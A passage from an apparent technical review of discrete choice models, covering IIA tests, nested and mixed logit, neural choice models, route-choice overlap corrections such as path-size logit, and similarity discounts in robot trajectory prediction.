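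The table shows how often the tests rejected constant odds when the odds were constant (false alarms), and how often they detected two nests of two options each. A reliable test would have a 5% false alarm rate. The detection rates are adjusted so that every test has that false alarm rate.

| People in the sample | False alarms, Hausman-McFadden | False alarms, Small-Hsiao | Detection, Hausman-McFadden | Detection, Small-Hsiao | Detection, pairs test |
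|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 7% | 10% | 6% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 6% | 25% | 10% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 11% | 5% | 69% | 26% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 5% | 81% | 42% | 97% |

With 1,000 people, the Hausman-McFadden test produced three times as many false positives as it should have, and after adjustment it failed to detect the nests three times out of four. The Small-Hsiao test had about the right rate of false positives but failed to detect the nests even more often.

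Part of the trouble with the Hausman-McFadden test comes from how people calculate it. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found 276 published studies that used it. The statistic should never be negative, yet 16.2% of the reported values were, and most researchers took a negative value as support for constant odds. Vijverberg traced the problem to the usual estimate of the sampling variance, which treats the people who chose the remaining options as a fixed group. A different draw of the random errors would have put different people in that group.

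In simulations where the odds were not constant, Vijverberg found that the usual version of the test flagged only some of the samples that a corrected version flagged, about 11% when samples had 1,000 people and 21% when they had 7,500. Many of the 276 studies may therefore have reached the wrong conclusion, in either direction.

In *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, Cheng and Long (2007) concluded from their simulations that tests which remove options are unsatisfactory for applied work. Their results fit an older impression that such tests often reject the assumption of constant odds when options seem distinct and fail to reject it when they are close substitutes.

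The pairs test doesn't identify similar options. With 10,000 people, it rejected the Boltzmann model in 89% of simulations where the errors were independent and normally distributed with unequal variances. No two options were similar in the relevant sense, so nesting would have been the wrong remedy.

### Who chooses the nests?

In most applications the researcher chooses the nests based on knowledge of the options. Kovach and Tserenjigmid point out that this often leaves several reasonable groupings. A study of car buyers could group cars by brand, body type or country of origin. People choosing a flat may group flats by neighbourhoods that exist only in their minds. The wrong grouping can bias the estimates of substitution and the predictions.

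Their axioms show what an analyst assumes by using nests at all. As in their method for finding groups, two options count as similar if the odds between them are constant. Under their main axiom, adding a third option, x, to a set that contains a and b must not change the odds between a and b if x is similar to both or to neither. If x is similar to only one, the odds may change. Luce's rule requires constant odds in both cases, and the axiom relaxes it just enough to allow the similarity effect.

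When at least three options are dissimilar to each other, the axiom holds exactly when people choose as if in two stages:

P(i | C) = [V(k) / Σ V(l)] · [u(i) / Σ u(j)].

Here V(k) is the value of the available part of nest k, and u(i) is the value of option i within its nest. The sums run over the available nests and over the available options in nest k. Kovach and Tserenjigmid call this nested stochastic choice. (Their theorem leaves out degenerate cases in which different groupings describe the same choices.)

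Nested logit is more restrictive than the general model because it requires V(k) to be the sum of the u values in the nest, raised to the power λ(k). Both models have constant odds within nests and between whole nests, the properties textbooks often use to describe nested logit. In one example of the general model, a nest is worth as much as its most noticeable member, so an expensive product that few people buy can draw customers to a cheaper one in the same nest. Nested logit can't produce this effect when λ is at or below 1.

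The value of a nest can also rise linearly with the sum of the u values, as it does in the elimination-by-aspects tree for the buses. That tree agrees with a nested logit on two equally good buses if the colours each have a weight of 0.41 and λ is 0.5. Both then give the car 41% of trips, so choices with one or two buses can't show which model is right. With a hundred buses, the tree gives the car about 2% of trips and the nested logit gives it 9%.

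Kovach and Tserenjigmid used a simulation with six options in two nests of three to test their method of finding nests from choices. The method found the right nests in every trial when the errors in the choice probabilities were small, and in 391 of 400 trials with the largest errors they tried. But it had data on every possible choice set, which few real studies can provide.

### Merging options before estimation

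An analyst can also merge similar options into one before estimating the model. This is standard for the outside option, a catch-all for everything the analyst doesn't list. In a study of breakfast cereals, it might include both pancakes and omelettes. In *Random Utility with Aggregation*, Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026, first posted in 2025) ask when it is safe to treat such a mixture as a single option.

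They find that either of two conditions is enough. The first is that nobody ranks a listed option between two members of the mixture. Identical buses meet this condition, so the analyst can treat them as one option called "bus", however many are running. The second is that the mix inside the merged option doesn't depend on which other options are available.

Nested logit adds little when the first condition holds. Liao and colleagues observe that it works best when the members of the outside option have highly correlated errors, as identical buses do, but that merging them may cause little bias then anyway. Nesting also doesn't solve the problem when the mix of options within the outside option varies across markets and the analyst can't observe it. For example, an expensive cereal might be sold mainly in rich areas, where people also have better alternatives to cereal. The outside option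 could then be more popular where the expensive cereal is available, which would violate regularity.

In their simulations, the outside option contained one alternative better than both listed options and one worse than both. When the mix of these two alternatives differed enough between markets, the estimates could reverse the ranking of the listed options. Nesting is therefore probably most useful when the analyst can observe each option and people treat the options as similar but still rank other options between them.

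Liao and colleagues advise listing an option separately if it is much better or worse than the options it would be grouped with, or if its availability varies between markets. They cite Tess Stafford's study of lobster fishers, which found that including crab-fishing sites in the outside option biased the estimates. Some crab sites are better than some lobster sites and others are worse, so the crab sites don't belong together in a single option.

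## What does mixed logit do about duplicates?

Mixed logit accounts for similarity through differences between people, rather than through nests that the analyst chooses. It assumes that each person follows the Boltzmann model but that tastes vary, so similar options appeal to the same people. A second bus then competes mainly for passengers who would have taken the first.

Let x(i) list the measured attributes of option i, and let α list the weights a person puts on them, so that the reward is α · x(i). If tastes vary across people or occasions with distribution G, then

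P(i | C) = ∫ [exp(α · x(i)) / Σ exp(α · x(j))] dG(α), with the sum running over every option j in C.

The part in brackets is the Boltzmann model for one set of tastes, and the integral averages it over all sets of tastes. If there are only a few kinds of people, the integral is a weighted sum, and the model is called a latent class model.

### Two kinds of commuter

Suppose half of all commuters assign reward k to the car and 0 to every bus, while the other half assign 0 to the car and k to every bus. With m identical buses, the first group drives with probability e^k / (e^k + m) and the second with probability 1 / (1 + m · e^k). The car's share is the average of the two.

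| k | One bus | Two buses | Ten buses | A hundred buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 42.5% | 21.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 48.7% | 42.4% | 17.7% |

IIA still holds within each group. At k = 2, a car lover's odds of taking the car over the blue bus are 7.4:1 whether or not the red bus is running. Across the whole population, however, adding the red bus raises the odds from 1:1 to about 1.5:1. Within each group, the red bus takes the same proportion of trips from the car as from the blue bus, but most of its passengers are bus lovers, who seldom drove before it was added.

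### The noise that remains

Mixed logit only partly corrects for duplicates because every commuter still has an independent Gumbel error for each bus. For each person, m identical buses act like one bus with a utility bonus of ln m. Varied tastes only reduce the number of people close enough to indifference for the bonus to change their choice. With a hundred buses, the bonus is 4.6, which is larger than even a car lover's preference of 4 for the car.

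Nested logit shrinks the bonus itself to λ ln m, so as λ approaches zero, the car's share approaches 50% however many buses there are. The two-group example can get this result only if k is very large, which also makes the car's share less sensitive to improvements in the bus. At k = 4, nearly everyone strongly prefers either the car or the bus. If there is one bus and its reward rises by one unit, the car's share falls only from 50% to 48%, whereas in nested logit it falls to 27%. A continuous range of tastes would reduce this side effect, since some commuters would be close to indifferent.

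Multinomial probit can remove the independent noise altogether, because the analyst can give its normal errors any correlation. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) traces its use for routes to Daganzo and Sheffi's work in 1977. Suppose the three errors have equal variances, the car's error is independent of the buses' errors, and the buses' errors have correlation ρ. With equal rewards, the car wins if its utility exceeds that of both buses. These two differences in utility have a correlation of (1 + ρ)/2, and the standard formula for two normal variables gives

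P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

The car's share is 33.3% at ρ = 0, 42.0% at 0.75, 48.4% at 0.99 and exactly 50% at 1. Nested logit gives almost the same shares at 0.75 and 0.99. At ρ = 1 the two buses always tie, so the model needs a separate rule to divide their passengers. If one bus is even slightly better, it takes them all.

### From tastes to correlated errors

In mixed logit, the correlations come from the attributes. Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, split a person's weights into the population average b and a personal deviation μ, so that the utility of option i is

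b · x(i) + μ · x(i) + ε(i).

The analyst can't observe μ, so μ · x(i) acts as part of the error. Options with similar attributes have similar values of this term. If V is the covariance matrix of μ, the errors of options i and j have covariance x(i)ᵀ V x(j).

Suppose the only taste that varies is the taste for buses, with standard deviation σ. The buses' errors then have a correlation of σ²/(σ² + 1.64), where 1.64 is the variance of the Gumbel error. The correlation is 0.75 when σ is about 2.2, but 0.99 only when σ is nearly 13. The analyst can also let the taste for red vary, so that a red bus's error is correlated with a red car's as well as with a blue bus's.

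The integral usually has no exact formula, so analysts simulate it. They draw a set of tastes from G, calculate the Boltzmann probability for those tastes, repeat this R times and take the average:

P̂(i | C) = (1/R) · Σ L(i; α_r),

where L(i; α_r) is the Boltzmann probability of option i under the r-th draw. They then adjust the parameters of G until the observed choices are as likely as possible, reusing the same random draws throughout so that the results don't jump about. The average is unbiased for any R, but its logarithm, which the estimation uses, is not. To make the simulation error negligible in large samples, R has to grow faster than the square root of the number of people.

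### Electric cars in California

Brownstone and Train applied mixed logit to a postal survey in which 4,654 Californian households each chose among six hypothetical vehicles that ran on petrol, methanol, natural gas or electricity. Their model had four random terms: one shared by all the non-electric vehicles, one shared by all the vehicles that didn't run on natural gas, one for size and one for luggage space. The estimates of the two fuel terms alone imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the errors of a petrol and a methanol vehicle, but only 0.23 between those of a petrol and an electric one.

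For a small electric car entering a market of petrol cars, the Boltzmann model predicted that it would take the same proportion of buyers from every size of petrol car. The mixed logit predicted that it would take proportionately more from small cars. Small cars already use less fuel, so replacing them would cut pollution less than replacing larger ones. When a large methanol car was added as well, the mixed logit predicted that the methanol car would draw buyers more heavily from large petrol cars than from small ones, and more heavily from petrol cars than from the electric car.

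These forecasts are plausible, but Brownstone and Train describe only their direction, and the vehicles were hypothetical, so sales data couldn't confirm the forecasts. The fit barely improved, with the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to a household's actual choice rising from 20.4% to 20.5%. The improvement was statistically significant with this many households, but two models can evidently fit the same choices almost equally well and still give different forecasts of where a new product's buyers will come from.

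Brownstone and Train also estimated a probit with the same four random terms. Simulation error could explain the entire difference in fit between the probit and the mixed logit.

### Choosing the distribution of tastes

The analyst also has to choose a shape for G. The usual choice, a normal distribution, can produce absurd forecasts. In one version of the vehicle model, Brownstone and Train gave the weight on price a normal distribution, which implies that some households prefer to pay more. The model then predicted that a 20% rise in the price of large petrol cars would increase the share of households choosing a large, expensive one.

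They replaced the normal distribution with a log-normal one for price and other attributes that everyone should value in the same direction. The estimation still failed until they set each of these weights' standard deviation equal to its mean. The new model fitted the data almost exactly as well as the earlier mixed logit with a single price weight, but it predicted considerably less switching away from large cars when their price rose. People who buy expensive cars tend to care less about price, and only the new model allowed for this. The survey data couldn't show which forecast was better.

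### What McFadden and Train proved

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model as closely as desired. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace the true utility function with a polynomial that is close to it everywhere. Each term of the polynomial is a function of the observed attributes multiplied by something unobserved, so it has the form of an attribute with a random weight.
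2. Add an independent Gumbel error multiplied by a very small number. Dividing all utilities by that number turns the model into a mixed logit with very large random weights.
3. Check that choices rarely change. If ties never occur, the best option usually leads by more than the two small changes could reverse.

The second step shows that mixed logit can remove the duplication problem by making the independent noise tiny compared with everything else. The theorem excludes exact duplicates, since it assumes that options are distinct and that ties have zero probability. This exclusion looks harmless for the buses. If the buses share a large random term and have only a little independent noise, the car's share approaches one half and the noise divides the other half evenly between the buses.

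The theorem doesn't show which attributes to include, how many polynomial terms are enough, or whether the data can determine them. McFadden and Train warn that if the random weights capture the true model exactly, the estimates may have no finite value, because shrinking the Gumbel noise always improves the fit. They consider this rare in practice because real specifications nearly always leave something out.

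Mixed logit is more seriously limited when the model has few attributes. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for a fixed list of options, mixed logit can match every random utility model across different choice sets exactly when no option's attributes are a weighted average of the other options' attributes. The weights must sum to one but may be negative. Meeting this condition generally requires at least n − 1 attributes for n options.

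Suppose three cars cost $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and price is the only attribute. Half the buyers rank the cheapest first, the most expensive second and the middle one last, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Varying the weight on price across buyers can't produce either ranking. A separate constant for the middle car doesn't help, because it makes that car better or worse for everyone. Adding the square of the price as a second attribute makes both rankings possible.

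The paper applies the result to four DVDs described by price and number of helpful reviews. Without separate constants, a mixed logit that is linear in those two attributes can't approximate half of the 24 possible rankings. Whatever the distribution of tastes, the model predicts that withdrawing one particular DVD will move at most 11% of customers to another specific one. Adding the squares and the product of the two attributes removes the restriction.

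The condition also fails whenever two options have identical recorded attributes. If the data don't include the buses' colour, the model gives everyone the same odds of choosing red over blue. That is fine for commuters who ignore colour, but the model can't represent a population where some strongly prefer red and others blue.

### Varied tastes or similar options?

A model in which people differ in how much they like buses has the same equation as one in which all buses share a random error. Brownstone and Train say that the two models differ only in interpretation. The choice of interpretation still matters for inferring what one commuter wants.

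In the two-group example, with one bus and k = 4, half the commuters might always be car lovers and the other half always bus lovers, or each commuter might become one or the other at random each day, with equal probability. Total trips are the same either way, but a commuter makes the same choice on two successive days about 96% of the time in the first case and only half the time in the second. Data on repeated choices by the same people can therefore distinguish the two explanations. Brownstone and Train used only one choice per household, so their estimates can't distinguish them.

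Even detecting varied tastes can be hard. McFadden and Train simulated 1,000 people choosing among three options, where the weight on one attribute was 1.5 for half of them and −0.5 for the other half. A test at the 5% level detected the variation in only 8% of simulations, little more than the 5% expected if tastes had not varied. The detection rate was 40% when half the people cared only about one attribute and the other half only about another.

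When McFadden and Train reanalysed the vehicle survey, they found that tastes for operating cost and for the availability of fuel stations also seemed to vary. But several other combinations of random terms fitted about as well, so in this case, at least, the choices alone weren't enough to determine which similarities people perceived.

Even with unlimited data, an analyst can't estimate a separate variance for every option's random term, because only differences in utility affect choices. *Mixtures of models*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL, recommends finding the smallest variance and fixing it at zero.

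### Neural networks that relax IIA

A flexible neural network can still impose IIA. In *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024), a network lets tastes vary but keeps the Boltzmann model of choice, so it can't represent travellers switching more readily between some modes than others. A nested logit, by contrast, predicted especially ready switching between car and train. *RUM-NN* (2025) keeps random utility but allows errors with any distribution, which helps with duplicates only if the errors are correlated.

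Other networks let an option's reward depend on what else is available. McFadden proposed this idea in the 1970s, and economists call it the universal or mother logit. It can match any choice probabilities, including ones that violate regularity, which no mixed logit can produce. But the resulting model is not always a random utility model.

*ResLogit* adds a correction to each option's reward, calculated from the rewards of all the options. In its bus example, every reward is 1 before correction, and the car gets 48.2% of trips. But the researchers set the parameters by hand, so the example doesn't show that the network would learn them from data. The car's share also depends on the rewards' arbitrary zero point. With the same parameters, the car would get 33% if every reward were 0 and 68% if every reward were 2, whereas adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the choice probabilities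 in the Boltzmann model.

In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build each option's reward from a base value, a term for each other option present, a term for each pair of other options, and so on. They tested the model on 81,086 London travel choices and 275,609 hotel searches on Expedia. The table gives the typical probability (again the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the option people chose, in data held back from training.

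| Model | Can rewards depend on other options? | London travel | Expedia hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | No | 42.1% | 7.2% |
| TasteNet | No | 49.7% | 7.6% |
| RUMnet | No | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| ResLogit | Yes | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| TCNet | Yes | 52.3% | 7.9% |
| DeepHalo | Yes | 52.6% | 8.0% |

DeepHalo did best on both datasets, but much of its improvement over the Boltzmann model doesn't depend on relaxing IIA in this way. RUMnet, whose rewards don't depend on the other options, achieved about four fifths of DeepHalo's gain in log-likelihood on the London dataset and about half on Expedia. Neither dataset comes from an experiment that added copies of an option.

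Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing similarity, using invented market shares for Pepsi, Coke, 7-Up and Sprite. In their example, consumers first choose between a cola and a non-cola, and nearly always prefer Pepsi to Coke. After training on 2,000 simulated choices from every possible set of drinks, the network correctly learned that Pepsi makes Coke less attractive relative to 7-Up and Sprite.

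On a dataset of shopping trips around San Francisco, limiting DeepHalo to terms for single options and pairs hardly affected the fit. But simple interactions can give very inaccurate predictions when there are many duplicates. Suppose a model has only base values and a fixed term for each other option present. To keep the car at 50% with two equally good buses, each bus must reduce the other's reward by ln 2. With three buses, each bus's reward falls by 2 ln 2, and the car's share rises to 57%. With ten buses, the car's share rises to 98%. The correct reduction for m buses is ln m, which grows much more slowly, so a model that learned the correction from pairs of buses would overcorrect as more were added.

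## How do route-choice models correct for overlapping routes?

A driver crossing a city can choose among thousands of routes, most of which share roads. Nearly all are close to some other route, though few are exact duplicates, so the bus problem varies in severity with how much the routes overlap. Transport researchers have the advantage of being able to measure this overlap on a map.

*Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions* (Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, 1999) restates the bus problem with three equally fast routes. One is separate, and the other two follow the same road except for a short stretch. The Boltzmann model gives each route a third of the trips, however short that stretch is. As that stretch gets shorter, the separate route's share should approach 1/2 and the other two routes' shares should approach 1/4 each.

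### Two measures of overlap

Cascetta and colleagues had proposed a remedy, C-logit, in 1996. It subtracts a commonality factor from each route's reward before applying the Boltzmann formula:

CF(i) = θ · ln Σ [L(i, j) / √(L(i) · L(j))]^γ, where the sum is over every route j in the choice set, including i.

L(i) is the length of route i, and L(i, j) is the length of road that i and j share. The analyst estimates θ and usually sets γ to 1 or 2. If a route shares no road with any other, the sum is 1 and the factor is zero.

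Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire's alternative, path-size logit, counts an overlapping route as less than one whole option. The path size of route i is

PS(i) = Σ [l(a) / L(i)] · [1 / N(a)], with the sum running over the links a of route i.

A link is a stretch of road between junctions, l(a) is its length, and N(a) is the number of routes in the choice set that use it. The choice probabilities are

P(i | C) = PS(i)^θ · exp(r(i)) / Σ PS(j)^θ · exp(r(j)),

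which amounts to adding θ · ln PS(i) to the reward.

Suppose two of the three routes share 90% of their length. Each of these two has a path size of 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. With θ = 1, the separate route gets 1/(1 + 0.55 + 0.55), or 47.6% of trips. The table shows the separate route's share for other amounts of overlap, again with θ = 1.

| Length shared by the other two routes | Path-size logit | C-logit, γ = 1 | C-logit, γ = 2 |
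|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| 90% | 47.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

When the routes are equally long and equally good, path-size logit with θ = 1 is identical to Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, with links (stretches of road) as the attributes and their lengths as the weights. The driver picks a link with probability proportional to its length, then takes one of the routes that use it.

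Path size also makes exact duplicates count together as one route, because each of m identical routes has a path size of 1/m. Nested logit does this only in the limit as λ goes to zero. But adding near-duplicates still increases their combined share of trips. If ten routes share the same 90% of their length, the separate route gets 34% of trips, and with a hundred such routes it gets 8%.

### Where path size comes from

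*Capturing Correlation in Large-Scale Route Choice Models* (Frejinger and Bierlaire, 2006) derives the path size formula by treating each link as a group of all the routes that use it. A group of m options with independent Gumbel errors gets a utility bonus of ln m, so each member's utility should be reduced by ln m. Averaging this correction along a route, weighted by link length, gives the path size. The derivation assumes that routes sharing a link have independent errors, so it leaves out the correlation that caused the problem. Frejinger and Bierlaire say this is why path size captures only part of the overlap.

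Researchers disagree about whether to fix θ at 1. Michael Scott Ramming argued in 2001 that theory requires this, but his estimate of θ differed significantly from both 0 and 1. Frejinger and Bierlaire would estimate θ, because in their derivation it equals one divided by the scale of the model. But the choice formula multiplies the whole reward by that same scale, so the scale cancels and the coefficient in the probabilities above is 1. Values above 1 overcorrect. With θ = 2 and two exact duplicates, the separate route would get two thirds of the trips.

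The theory behind C-logit is even weaker. Cascetta and colleagues proposed three versions of its commonality factor without saying which to use, and Ramming found that two of them produced estimates with the wrong sign.

### Changing the reward instead of the errors

C-logit and path-size logit lower the rewards of overlapping routes. Unlike nested models, they leave the errors independent, which keeps the simple Boltzmann formula. *Choice probabilities and correlations in closed-form route choice models* (2021) attributes the popularity of such penalties to their simplicity, but calls them a "trick" to mimic the effect of overlap. Path size is still in use, for example in *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026), which sets θ to 1.

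The drawback appears when conditions change. Suppose roadworks on the unshared stretch of one overlapping route lower its reward by 1. Its drivers can avoid the delay by switching to the other overlapping route, which is nearly identical. The table compares path-size logit with a nested logit (λ = 0.14) that gives the same shares before the roadworks.

| Route | Before | After, path-size logit | After, nested logit |
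|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 47.6% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Overlapping, delayed | 26.2% | 11.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Overlapping, not delayed | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.0% |

In path-size logit, the delay sends most of the departing drivers to the separate route. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) point out in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* that models with such corrections keep the constant-odds property unless the analyst updates the correction as conditions change. Here the path sizes depend only on length, so the delay doesn't affect them.

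As the delay grows, the separate route's share rises towards 1/1.55, or about 65%. Closing the delayed route would return that share to 50%, because the route that overlapped it would then have a path size of 1. Reopening a route so slow that nobody takes it would therefore raise the separate route's share from 50% to about 65%. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce it.

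*Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) writes C-logit and path-size logit in the form of McFadden's generating function, but it takes the path sizes as given. Each model is therefore a proper random utility model for one fixed list of routes. Problems arise when the list changes, as it does whenever a planner forecasts the effect of a new road or a closure.

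### Detours that nobody takes

The same flaw makes path size sensitive to absurd routes. A long detour that shares most of a sensible route reduces that route's path size, even if no driver would consider the detour. Ramming's generalized version makes longer routes count for less by replacing N(a) with the sum of (L(i)/L(j))^γ over the routes j that use link a. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes this version and related ones. In a study of trips combining several modes of transport, Hoogendoorn-Lanser and colleagues got the best fit with γ = 14. At that value, if one of two routes is 10% longer than the other, a road they share counts 79% towards the shorter route and 21% towards the longer one.

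Frejinger and Bierlaire object that γ has no clear interpretation, and show that when γ is very large, the shortest of several overlapping routes may get no penalty. Their example of this uses γ = 3,000, far above 14.

*Path Size Logit route choice models* develops an adaptive version that discounts routes with very low choice probabilities. In the roadworks example, as drivers abandoned the delayed route, it would stop counting, which removes the jump from 65% to 50%. The path sizes and choice probabilities then depend on each other, so the analyst has to search for consistent values. Such values always exist, but they are unique only under certain conditions.

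### Shared errors on named roads

Models with correlated errors avoid these problems but are harder to estimate. One such model treats every link as a nest, which would mean 34,000 nests in Boston's network. Ramming had too many links to estimate a separate coefficient for each, and found that generalized path-size logit fitted better.

In *Capturing Correlation in Route Choice Models using Subnetworks* (2006), Frejinger and Bierlaire give a shared error term only to routes that use the same well-known road, even if they use different stretches of it. They tested this on 1,693 GPS-recorded trips by 24 vehicles around Borlänge, Sweden. Path-size logit fitted slightly better than the Boltzmann model, and the models with shared error terms fitted much better than either. Once the shared error terms were included, the path-size coefficient was no longer significantly different from zero.

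That coefficient was sensitive to the data in any case. In an earlier analysis it had been significantly negative, as if drivers preferred overlapping routes, and it became positive after Frejinger and Bierlaire cleaned the data and removed trips under two minutes. Their method of listing routes may also have inflated it. For a fifth of the origin-destination pairs, the algorithm found none of the routes drivers had taken, so the researchers added those routes by hand. The added routes overlapped little with the algorithm's, which made the chosen routes look unusually distinct.

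### When the analyst lists only a sample of routes

If every route has the same chance of entering the sample, the Boltzmann model needs no correction. But practical algorithms favour short routes. Frejinger and Bierlaire (2007), in *Random Sampling of Alternatives for Route Choice Modeling*, correct for this by adding

ln(k(i) / q(i))

to the reward of each sampled route during estimation. Here q(i) is the probability of drawing route i on any one draw, and k(i) is the number of times it was drawn, plus one if it is the route the driver chose. If the algorithm is twice as likely to draw one route as another, that route's correction is lower by ln 2 for the same k, which offsets its overrepresentation.

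The correction was tested on 3,000 simulated choices in a small network with 170 routes, with routes sampled in ten draws for each choice. The table shows the estimated coefficients, with path size computed either from the sampled routes or from all 170.

| Model | Path size | Length | Speed bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| No correction, path size from sample | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
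| Correction, path size from sample | 0.44 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| No correction, path size from all routes | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| Correction, path size from all routes | 1.03 | −0.29 | −0.08 |

The only model that recovered all three parameter values within sampling error computed path size from all the routes, but a real network has too many routes for that. *Sampling of alternatives for route choice modeling* (Frejinger, Bierlaire and Ben-Akiva, 2009) therefore approximates path size from the sampled routes and their sampling probabilities. In simulations, this expanded path size outperformed the original.

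However, the simulated drivers considered every route, which Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire call unrealistic for real drivers. If people consider only a few routes, a path size computed from all the routes penalises a route for overlapping with others the driver never considered.

### Choosing one link at a time

Recursive logit avoids listing routes. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, have the driver choose only the next link at each junction, taking into account how good the rest of the journey will be. Let v(a) be the reward of link a, and V(k) the expected utility of continuing from the end of link k to the destination, where V is zero. Then

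V(k) = ln Σ exp(v(a) + V(a)), with the sum running over the links a that the driver can take next.

The driver takes link a with probability exp(v(a) + V(a) − V(k)). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels the intermediate V terms, so the route's probability is exp(total reward) / exp(V(origin)). This is the Boltzmann model over every possible route, including infinitely many with loops. The model therefore also has the bus problem, because the fork at the end of the shared road adds ln 2 to that road's value.

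Mai and colleagues' nested version gives each link its own scale:

V(k) = λ(k) · ln Σ exp((v(a) + V(a)) / λ(k)).

The fork now adds λ ln 2, and the separate route gets a probability of 1/(1 + 2^λ), as in nested logit. This correction works only if the overlapping routes divide after the shared road. If drivers travel the other way, these routes divide at the start and merge for the last 90%, so the driver chooses among all three routes at the origin with independent errors, and each gets a probability of 1/3 whatever the values of λ.

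The other correction, link size, is for models in which travelers choose a route one link at a time. These models can't use path size because it is calculated for a whole route. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom instead use the flow that a preliminary model predicts on each link, and they assign lower utility to links with more predicted flow. The analyst has to set the preliminary model's coefficients in advance, as Mai and colleagues did.

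Link size also depends on how the map divides the roads into links. Suppose each of the three routes has ten links and the overlapping pair shares nine. With the coefficient that Mai and colleagues estimated (−0.227), the separate route's share is almost exactly 50%. If the map cuts every link in two, that share rises to 66%, although the roads are the same.

### A comparison on observed trips

Mai and colleagues compared four recursive models on 1,832 trips from the Borlänge data. They tested each model 40 times, each time estimating it on a random 80% of the trips and testing it on the rest. The table gives each model's log-likelihood on the full data, where a value closer to zero means a better fit, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the routes drivers took in the test data.

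| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability in test data |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | −6,303.9 | 3.4% |
| Nested recursive logit | −6,187.9 | 3.6% |
| Recursive logit with link size | −6,045.6 | 3.9% |
| Nested recursive logit with link size | −5,952.0 | 4.1% |

Link size alone improved the fit more than twice as much as nesting alone, and the two together did best. This suggests that each captures something the other misses, which fits the nested model's failure to account for overlap between routes that merge. The evidence comes from one uncongested network and, judging from Frejinger and Bierlaire's account of the data, a couple of dozen vehicles. If so, random splits would usually put trips by the same driver in both samples. The comparison also measures prediction under existing conditions, so it doesn't show which model would best predict the effect of a closure.

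### Flows and learned rewards

Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen account for overlap within the choice model itself. In their model, each traveller spreads trips over the whole network as a flow, choosing the flow with the highest total utility after subtracting a penalty for concentration. Routes that share a link add to the flow on that link, so substitution between routes depends on their overlap, and the model needs no list of routes. If, as a simple illustration, the penalty is each link's length times the square of its flow, the separate route in the 90% example gets 48.7% of trips in either direction of travel.

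Machine-learning researchers have approached the same problem through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) trained neural networks on taxi trips in Shanghai. The networks predicted routes better than conventional choice models, even for destinations absent from the training data.

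Such models can predict better without correcting for overlap. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) explains that the maximum-entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recursion as recursive logit, so it too gives the three routes a third each. A neural network could learn to lower the reward of heavily shared roads, much as link size does, but the analyst couldn't then tell whether drivers dislike those roads or the network is compensating for overlap. Tran and colleagues want researchers to state which kind of correlation their model represents and to test it against how people substitute between routes, but they find little evidence so far from real interventions.

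## How does a robot's model of people discount similar trajectories?

Robots use the Boltzmann model to predict how people will move, and to infer what people want from the movements they choose. Roboticists usually treat each trajectory, meaning a whole path of motion, as one option in the model. Someone carrying a mug around a laptop can take infinitely many trajectories, each only slightly different from its neighbours. An analyst can count how many routes on a road map use each link, but these trajectories aren't divided into links.

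In *LESS is More*, Andreea Bobu, Dexter Scobee and three colleagues proposed a discount for similar trajectories called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". In their example, which resembles the car and the buses, one path leads left around an obstacle and another leads right. Both are equally good, so a person takes each half the time. If there are two more paths on the right that barely differ from the original right-hand path, the Boltzmann model gives each of the four paths a probability of 1/4, so the left path's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4. LESS keeps it at 1/2 and gives each right-hand path 1/6.

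*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes the same work, argues that this kind of imbalance is normal in robotics. The space of possible movements is continuous but has boundaries, so some trajectories have far more near neighbours than others. Paths that squeeze between two obstacles or take a robot arm close to its joint limits have few. The Boltzmann model gives a crowded region more total probability than a sparse one, even when the individual paths in both are equally good.

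### From identical features to similar ones

The robot describes each trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as its length and its distance from an obstacle, and the reward R depends only on these features. LESS starts from Gul and colleagues' attribute rule, in which a person draws an attribute and then an option that has it. Each distinct list of feature values becomes an attribute with weight exp(R), so every trajectory has exactly one attribute. If m(ξ) trajectories share the features of ξ, counting ξ itself, then

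P(ξ) = [exp(R(φ(ξ))) / Σ exp(R(x))] · [1 / m(ξ)], with the sum running over the distinct feature lists x in the choice set.

This has the same form as Faro's Luce model with replicas, where two trajectories are replicas if their features are identical.

In a continuous space, two trajectories almost never have exactly the same features, so this version would correct almost nothing. The second step therefore replaces the count m(ξ) with a total of similarities:

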